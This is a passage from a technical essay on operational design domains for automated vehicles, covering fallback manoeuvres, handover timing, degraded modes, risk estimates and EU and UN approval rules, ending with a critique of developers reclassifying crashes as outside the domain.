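where C(t, T) is the set of all conditions that the vehicle may meet between t and t + T. If the vehicle stops before it reaches the boundary, these conditions all lie in D, so a fallback that works only in D is enough. For a sudden exit, F has to extend beyond D.

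Brettin and colleagues propose limiting remote operation to places where the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. A separate system, designed only for that manoeuvre, would stop the vehicle. This departs from ISO 23793-1, a standard that makes such manoeuvres a function of the ADS. The separation is attractive because stopping without hitting anyone is a smaller task than driving through the construction site. But the stopping system would still face the workers and missing lane lines that may be why the ADS excluded the site. Brettin and colleagues accept that F cannot be unlimited, and that the open-world problem could return inside the stopping system.

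Another approach is to check the stopping path in advance. Under the "free corridor" method, which Brettin and colleagues review, a remotely driven vehicle must always have enough clear road ahead to brake if the connection fails. At 30 km/h, with half a second to notice the failure and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the corridor would have to be about 13 metres long. The fallback therefore depends on a recent observation instead of a list of conditions. The corridor does not protect people behind the vehicle.

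### Handing over to a driver

At level 3, the system's first fallback is to ask a person to take over. The ESPLANADE project identified three hazards in this kind of handover. In "mode confusion", the person and the system disagree about who is driving. An "unfair transition" forces control on someone who is not ready. A handover can also get "stuck" when neither side completes it, and driving suffers as a result.

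UN Regulation No. 157 has measures against all three. During the handover, the vehicle displays a picture of hands on a steering wheel, along with other warnings. It must keep driving while it waits for the driver, and unless there is a severe failure, it may not begin a minimal risk manoeuvre until ten seconds after the request. If the driver does not respond, the system eventually stops the vehicle, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

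These figures give the distance the vehicle needs. At speed v, in metres per second, it covers 10v metres in ten seconds and then another v²/(2 × 4) metres while braking. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, this makes

361 + 163 = 524 metres

and takes about 19 seconds. The table compares the distances at several speeds with the shortest forward detection range that the regulation allows.

| Speed | Ten-second handover | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum detection range |
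|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

The total is 524 metres if the vehicle holds a constant speed during the handover. The vehicle may slow down while it waits, and doing so at 1 metre per second squared reduces the total to 396 metres, which is still more than two and a half times the minimum detection range. That range is long enough for an emergency stop, since braking from 130 km/h at 5 metres per second squared takes 130 metres, which leaves about half a second to react. The regulation sets the range for avoiding obstacles, not for giving the driver time to take over.

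For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the system must ask the driver to take over while it still has time to stop before reaching the event. This is straightforward because the map shows the exit miles ahead. The regulation also defines "unplanned" events, which are unknown in advance but very likely to happen at some point, such as roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The system must make its request as soon as it detects one of these.

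If a vehicle travelling at a constant 130 km/h detects that the lane markings end 150 metres ahead, it reaches the unmarked road after 4.2 seconds, less than halfway through the minimum handover period. If the driver never responds, the vehicle travels another 374 metres over nearly 15 seconds before it stops. The regulation requires the vehicle to follow an appropriate path during this final manoeuvre even if it cannot detect lane markings. The developer therefore has to design and test the system for some driving outside the conditions in which the driver may switch it on.

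Fog leaves even less time because it can reduce the detection range. If a fog bank cuts the range to 50 metres, the regulation's table supports a speed of only 70 km/h. Slowing from 130 to 70 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes 4.2 seconds and 116 metres. During that time, the vehicle is going too fast to stop for an obstacle at the edge of its detection range if it brakes at the rate the table assumes.

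Longer-range sensors would help with objects on a straight road, but not with conditions that lie round a bend or begin without warning. Information from outside the vehicle can warn of conditions that its sensors can't yet detect. CEDR, an association of European road authorities, notes that an ADS typically has more ways to respond if it receives information earlier. A radio message about roadworks two kilometres ahead would make an unplanned event almost a planned one. But somebody has to know about the hazard and send the message, which nobody can do for a load that has just fallen from a lorry.

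A stop is also short enough that an unrelated danger is unlikely to begin during it. If such a danger arises once per 1,000 hours of driving, the chance that it begins during a particular 19-second stop is about one in 190,000. A developer could reasonably accept a fallback that cannot handle this coincidence. The same reasoning does not apply to whatever caused the exit, such as heavy rain, because it is present for the whole stop.

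### Slowing down and narrowing the domain

When conditions worsen, stopping is often a poor response, because the vehicle may still be able to drive safely at a lower speed. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer, considers a vehicle following another on a motorway when the weather changes. A following distance that was safe on the dry road may become unsafe as soon as rain or snow begins, even though neither the driver nor the system has made a mistake.

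A simple example shows how fast the vehicle could recover. Suppose two cars travel at 100 km/h, 50 metres apart, when they reach snow. The car in front has good tyres and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, while the automated car behind can manage only 2 and needs half a second to react. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, the automated car needs a gap of

14 + 193 − 129 = 78 metres

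where the terms are its reaction distance, its braking distance and the braking distance of the car in front. It has only 50. If it first slows to 90 km/h, however, the necessary gap falls to about 40 metres. Slowing by that much at 1 metre per second squared takes 2.8 seconds. Fraunhofer's researchers use the available braking capacity and the time needed to become safe again to decide whether the vehicle should continue or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. In this example, a short reduction in speed seems much better than a stop on a snowy motorway.

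The same reasoning applies when part of the vehicle fails. In 2018, Colwell and colleagues proposed a "restricted operational domain", a subset of the ODD in which a vehicle can still drive in a degraded mode. As Brettin and colleagues describe it, if a sensor failure shortens a vehicle's detection range, the vehicle could continue within narrower limits and perhaps finish its trip. In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center object that the usual ODD is static and similarly propose adapting it when the system is impaired.

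In slides, Mut distinguishes the ODD from the system's capability. In one example, the system can function safely with braking forces of up to 3 kilonewtons, but its ODD extends only to 2, which leaves a margin. A fault that reduced the capability to 2.5 kilonewtons would not change the ODD, but one that reduced it to 1.5 would require a narrower ODD.

Narrowing the domain can itself cause an exit. Suppose a vehicle can drive day and night with all its sensors, but only by day without its laser scanner. If the scanner fails at midnight, the vehicle is immediately outside its new domain, although nothing on the road has changed. The developer has to plan for this too, and prediction helps little because a scanner can fail at any time. A degraded mode, such as daytime driving without the scanner, therefore reduces the number of stops but does not remove the need for a fallback.

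How much hardware a vehicle needs depends on what it must do after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, distinguish three policies: drive on normally, drive on in a degraded mode, or only carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. They model a vehicle in layers such as sensing, computing, power and braking, and score its performance on a task by the weakest layer the task requires. A vehicle with 90 per cent of its normal sensing and 40 per cent of its normal braking would score 40 per cent on a task that requires both. They also check each direction around the vehicle separately, because a vehicle can keep most of its sensing and still have none on one side. Their values are synthetic, so the model shows how to reason about a design but does not establish that any real vehicle is safe.

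The check for each direction matters a great deal for stopping, because a vehicle that has lost its rear sensors can still brake in its lane but cannot judge whether it is safe to move across to the hard shoulder. UN Regulation No. 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, and such systems must be able to sense traffic behind them. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* that developers need hierarchies of minimal risk conditions for this reason. For the port lorry, the hierarchy might begin with the distribution centre's car park, followed by a lay-by, the verge and finally its own lane.

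### Where it is dangerous to stop

A minimal risk condition is the least risky state a vehicle can reach, which may still carry more risk than people should accept. A taxonomy cited by Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguishes it from a safe condition. In earlier work, several members of the group simulated a remotely driven vehicle that lost its connection on an urban road and braked straight ahead in its lane with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this strategy could be unsafe.

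Suppose two vehicles travel at 50 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. In that time, the driver covers 21 metres. If both vehicles brake equally hard, they collide. If the vehicle in front brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the one behind at 6, they never come closer than about 8 metres. Gentle braking by the vehicle in front protects the people behind it. But it takes longer, so the vehicle in front spends more time in whatever conditions made it stop.

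Where the vehicle stops also matters. The UN regulation requires it to choose the stopping area that minimises risk as far as circumstances allow, which may be its own lane if it has nothing better. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that new global rules for fully automated driving had been adopted, but similar questions remain open under them. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should finish at a full stop with its parking brake on, but how it gets there depends on the situation and the system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) says that in April SAE International pointed out that the draft rules on reporting failures did not require a manufacturer to report a vehicle that stopped successfully in an unsafe place, and did not define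 an unsafe place. On that reading, a vehicle has completed its fallback even if it stops just beyond a blind bend.

A vehicle must not stop on a level crossing. If the port lorry is 16.5 metres long and the danger zone across the tracks is 12 metres wide, it needs 5.7 seconds to clear the crossing at 5 metres per second. If an alarm goes off during those seconds, the lorry has to keep driving. Its fallback must therefore include driving clear of the crossing, and it should enter only if it can expect to do so even after a fault. A vehicle entering a two-kilometre tunnel at 50 miles an hour must meet the same condition for about 90 seconds. Similarly, a burning metro train is usually safer continuing to the next station than stopping in the tunnel, where passengers are harder to evacuate.

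Developers can mark places where it is dangerous to stop, such as crossings and tunnels, on the map in advance and treat the last stopping place before each one as the point where the vehicle commits to going through. This works because crossings and tunnels do not move, but a flood can make an ordinary stretch of road dangerous to stop on. Once a lorry is in the water, it may stall if it drives on into a deeper part, and the water may rise around it if it stays. It therefore has to stop before it enters, which it can do only if it recognises the flat, shining surface ahead as a flood and not a wet road.

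## How much risk remains, and what regulators ask for

A developer can accept that no ODD makes the world finite and still defend the restriction by arguing only that a narrow domain makes surprises rarer and the remaining risk acceptable. This argument doesn't require a complete list of possible surprises, but it does depend on how often they occur, and narrowing a domain can make some kinds rarer and others more common.

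### Four sources of harm

While the lorry from the port is driving itself, its conditions are either inside or outside the written ODD. If they are inside, the danger may be one that the developer knew about or one that no attribute describes. If they are outside, the system has either detected that it left the ODD or failed to detect it.

| Source of harm | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
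| Known conditions inside the ODD | The lorry misjudges a gap at a roundabout in drizzle | Training, testing, excluding the condition |
| Unlisted conditions inside the ODD | Mud on a bend | Physical checks, lower speed |
| Recognised exits | A car hits the lorry after it stops for heavy rain | Safer stopping places, fewer exits |
| Missed exits | The lorry drives on because its sensor underestimates the rain | A better monitor, fewer exits |

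The expected number of harms per hour is the sum of the four:

R = K·h₁ + U·h₂ + E·(1 − m)·h₃ + E·m·h₄

Here K, U and E are the hourly rates of known dangerous conditions, unlisted conditions and exits from the ODD, and m is the share of exits that the monitor misses. Each h is the chance that one such event causes harm. A narrower ODD usually lowers K and U because the lorry drives in fewer kinds of conditions. But it tends to raise E, since a lorry limited to light rain leaves its ODD more often than one that can also drive in moderate rain.

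### A wide domain and a narrow one

For now, this calculation covers only unlisted conditions and missed exits, and assumes that each such event has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm. The rates in the table are invented.

| | Wide domain | Narrow domain |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted conditions per hour | 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Exits per hour | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| Exits missed | 5% | 5% |
| Harms per hour from unlisted conditions | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
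| Harms per hour from missed exits | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The narrow domain halves the unlisted conditions but is almost four times as dangerous overall. To match the wide domain, its monitor would have to miss only 1 per cent of exits. Even that comparison flatters the narrow domain, because the developer could install the better monitor in the wide one too and bring its total down to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. With the same monitor in both, the narrow domain is safer only if

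m < (0.5 × 10⁻⁴) / (0.9 × 10⁻²) ≈ 0.56%

Preventing exits also helps. The forecast check before departure cut the lorry's expected rain exits from 40 to five in 500 trips. With the original monitor, an eightfold cut in all exits would lower this part of the narrow domain's risk to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, roughly the same as that of a wide domain using the same check. Narrowing therefore reduces this part of the risk only when exits are rare or the monitor catches nearly all of them.

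The other two sources of harm can change the result in either direction. If one recognised exit in 10,000 leads to harm, perhaps because the lorry stops in a bad place, a narrow domain with a perfect monitor still has a total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The wide domain with its original monitor has 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so perfect detection gains little.

Known conditions cause less harm in the narrow domain, which excludes the heavy rain and night driving that the lorry handles badly. Suppose they cause 6 × 10⁻⁶ harms per hour in the wide domain and 1 × 10⁻⁶ in the narrow one. Adding these to the totals in the table gives 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the wide domain and 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the narrow one. Avoiding conditions the system is known to handle badly is probably the best reason to restrict an ODD, but it is a different reason from making surprises rarer.

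### Estimating the rates

Public field evidence on either rate is scarce. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla includes nine crashes but no miss rate, and Loba and colleagues' safety argument for trucks contains no test results. Manufacturers may have better figures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to report operation outside the ODD every year, as aggregated data per hour or per kilometre. The reports go to the authorities, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

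Such reports would probably undercount missed exits. The regulation requires the vehicle to record 17 kinds of occurrence, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and minimal risk manoeuvres, but not ODD exits. A lorry that fails to detect heavy rain and drives through it without crashing may leave no entry in the log.

Unlisted conditions seem impossible to count, but statisticians have a partial answer in the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the things observed exactly once to estimate how much remains unobserved. Suppose engineers review 100,000 hours of recordings and find ten kinds of dangerous condition that each occurred once. The estimated rate at which new kinds will appear is then

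10 / 100,000 = 10⁻⁴ per hour

The estimate covers only conditions that the reviewers would recognise as dangerous, and it assumes that future traffic will resemble the recorded traffic. Still, a developer can use it to check whether a narrow ODD makes surprises rarer, by comparing recordings from a narrow domain and a wider one.

Checking whether the remaining risk is acceptable takes longer. The EU regulation suggests an "indicative" limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit from driving data alone, a fleet needs about 30 million hours without a fatality. Driving ten hours a day, 10,000 vehicles would take 300 days and 100 trucks would take more than 80 years. Before launch, a developer therefore has to rely mostly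 on indirect evidence, such as simulation and tests of individual parts.

### What standards ask for instead of completeness

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera misreading a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Heavy rain is a known hazardous scenario for the lorry, and mud is an unknown one until engineers discover the problem. They can then change the system or restrict its use until the lorry handles mud safely.

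Under the standard, the developer sets a criterion for acceptable risk, searches for unknown hazardous scenarios with methods such as long road trials and randomised simulation, and argues that the remaining risk meets the criterion. The standard does not ask for proof that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain. This is a more honest aim than completeness, but the strength of the argument depends on how well the developer searches.

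UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, is based on a safety case. It lists topics the case must address, including the ODD and what happens outside it, and calls for an independent assessment, though it sets no pass mark for driving. The list is also finite, but it prompts engineers to consider hazards they might have overlooked.

Loba and colleagues cite an interpretation of UL 4600 under which engineers build the product around the safety case, instead of writing the case just before deployment. Engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, a bias that has already contributed to severe incidents in aviation. For example, a lorry developer with thousands of rain tests and no mud tests could easily write a well-supported argument that covers rain but leaves out mud.

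### The duty to recognise the boundary

EU law makes the containment premise a legal duty. Under the 2022 regulation, the ADS "shall recognise its ODD conditions and boundaries of the ODD". It must also detect when a condition no longer holds, anticipate exits, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre at the boundary. The conditions it must recognise include rain and snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area.

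The word "include" leaves the list open, but the manufacturer sets the ODD conditions, so the duty to detect an exit covers only the conditions it wrote down. A broader provision requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the vehicle is "safely controlled" in untested conditions that may occur within the ODD. Read strictly, this covers the muddy bend. In practice, an authority can hardly demand a demonstration for a condition that neither side has thought of, and the regulation limits the duty in critical traffic to "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios.

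It is hard to predict how strictly authorities will apply these rules. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, explain that the manufacturer chooses how to define the ODD but must justify the choice. The authority must conduct or witness some physical tests but decides how many. Their guidance, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, does not interpret the section on driving at ODD boundaries.

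In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking, in which a vehicle parks itself. The rules limit speed to 30 km/h and require the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. A narrow domain can therefore support a much stricter requirement than an open road could. The regulation also allows a vehicle that briefly appears to leave its ODD because of a positioning error to continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside, which should prevent some needless stops.

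The United Nations rules that governments approved on 24 June 2026 consist of two instruments. The first, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. The UN sent it to the parties on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. The second is a global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 26. NHTSA's earlier *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explained that each party to the underlying agreement would have to start its own national process to incorporate such a regulation, and could decide that it was unable to.

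The UN rules depend less on fixed tests than earlier vehicle regulations did. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the drafters put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) predicted that regulators would audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions".

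According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This benchmark is useful for surprises because it applies to situations nobody has listed. If a resident is waving drivers back from a bridge that a flood has undermined, a court or an investigator can ask what a careful driver would have done. The EU regulation compares the vehicle with a manually driven one in comparable situations "within the operational design domain". Excluding heavy rain therefore removes some of the danger from both sides of the comparison, so the manufacturer can't count a dry-weather record as an improvement on human driving in all weathers.

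Even the UN drafters had trouble deciding where a list should end. When an animal welfare group proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users, some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The draft's scenarios already described animal behaviour, and the experts postponed the question.

China has gone further than most countries towards binding national rules. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which covers levels 3 and 4, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to the English summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a level 3 system "shall perform a minimum risk maneuver" if the person fails to take over. In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation and licensing system, but Gardner noted in July 2026 that the government still had to develop the secondary legislation.

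### How a domain ages

The risk estimate and the approval both describe the domain at one point in time, but the domain keeps changing. A council rebuilds a junction on the lorry's route, delivery riders switch to faster electric bikes, and drivers learn that the lorry always brakes when they cut in. The lorry ages too. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to manage both new traffic scenarios and wear, especially of sensors.

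Some of these changes take the road outside the written ODD, where a monitor may detect them, but others stay within the definition. A faster electric bike still counts as a cyclist, so the lorry keeps driving even as its old test results become less relevant. Such changes complicate fixed approval. Ciuffo and colleagues say that authorities should not need further verification tests in approved locations after granting approval. Authorities would then rely largely on reports from the road to learn that a location has changed.

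A simple model shows why the speed of those reports matters. If λ new kinds of dangerous condition appear each year and engineers take an average of T years to find and fix each one, an average of λ·T are unresolved at any time. With six new kinds a year, that average is two if finding and fixing each one takes four months, and six if it takes a year.

Fleet size affects how soon a rare condition appears. If a condition occurs once per 100,000 hours, 100 lorries each operating ten hours a day would take about 100 days to meet it, while 10,000 lorries would take about a day. But the larger fleet would also meet it more often until the fix arrives.

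EU rules require a manufacturer to notify authorities without delay of any collision that happens while the ADS is engaged and causes an injury needing medical assistance. The manufacturer must also report, within a month, any case of driving outside the ODD that it has to remedy. According to Gardner, the UN rules also require manufacturers to report safety-related incidents and system failures, and to keep monitoring and improving the system after deployment.

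Suppose the lorry skids on a muddy bend and injures someone. The developer could enable it to recognise mud and slow down, lower its speed limit on that stretch at harvest time, or exclude muddy roads from the ODD. Excluding them looks like the least work, but the lorry can still meet mud, which now counts as an exit from the ODD instead of an unlisted condition. If the lorry meets mud once per 100,000 hours, with a 1 per cent chance of harm each time, the risk before the revision is 10⁻⁷ harms per hour. A monitor that misses half of the muddy stretches halves the risk from driving on mud, not counting any harm from the extra stops, while one that cannot detect mud leaves the risk unchanged.

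Expanding the ODD also requires a review. Ciuffo and colleagues say that the manufacturer has to amend its EU approval when it adds locations, which may mean more tests. Draft UN guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is more flexible. A new area may need no change to the ODD if its conditions already fall within the definition and the manufacturer has considered them, but different traffic laws or driving behaviour would require an amended safety case. This avoids repeated paperwork for similar roads, but relies heavily on the definition to describe what matters about a place.

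For valet parking, the 2026 EU rules require a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. An operator can assess a new ramp in a car park before it opens, but a burst pipe that floods the lowest level would be an unplanned change.

### Moving a failure outside the ODD

A developer that can revise its ODD may be tempted to do so to protect its safety claim. After the crash on the muddy bend, it could say that it never designed the lorry for mud, so the crash happened outside the ODD and the claim of safety inside it still stands. This is easy to argue under a restrictive definition, because almost every crash scene contains something that nobody listed, but if the developer can always argue this, its claim can't be refuted.

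Reclassifying crashes as outside the ODD can also lower the published crash rate without making anyone safer. Suppose a fleet drives ten million hours and has 30 injury crashes, or three per million hours. If the developer reclassifies 12 of them, the published rate inside the ODD falls to 1.8 per million hours.

EU law makes it harder to reclassify a crash as outside the ODD. The approval certificate records the declared ODD, and the approval authority must keep the supporting documents available for at least ten years after production ends, so later changes can be traced. The duty to notify authorities of an injury applies whenever the ADS was engaged at the time of the collision, even outside the ODD. Evidence that the lorry had left its ODD also suggests that the lorry failed to detect the exit and stop, as required.

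The protection is weaker before approval. Ciuffo and colleagues quote a rule that authorities must disregard any listed test scenario that falls outside the vehicle's ODD. A manufacturer can therefore avoid a difficult test by excluding the condition from the ODD. This is an evasion unless the vehicle can detect the condition on the road and respond to it. An authority that accepts the exclusion should ask for evidence of that detection in place of the missing test.

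Revising an ODD after a crash is often right for future trips, but applying the new definition to past trips is an abuse. Safety reports should give the crash rate under the definition in force at the time, and also a rate that counts every crash with the system engaged, inside the ODD or not. In the example, the second rate stays at three per million hours.

Vague wording remains a problem even with dated documents. If a limit is as loose as the Capri shuttle's "small depths only" for snow, a developer and an injured pedestrian can each cite the same approved text in their favor. GlobalAutoRegs reports a proposal to replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" in the UN guidance on operation outside the ODD. The new phrase is more neutral about blame, but an investigator can apply it only if the conditions were precise enough to determine whether they were met.
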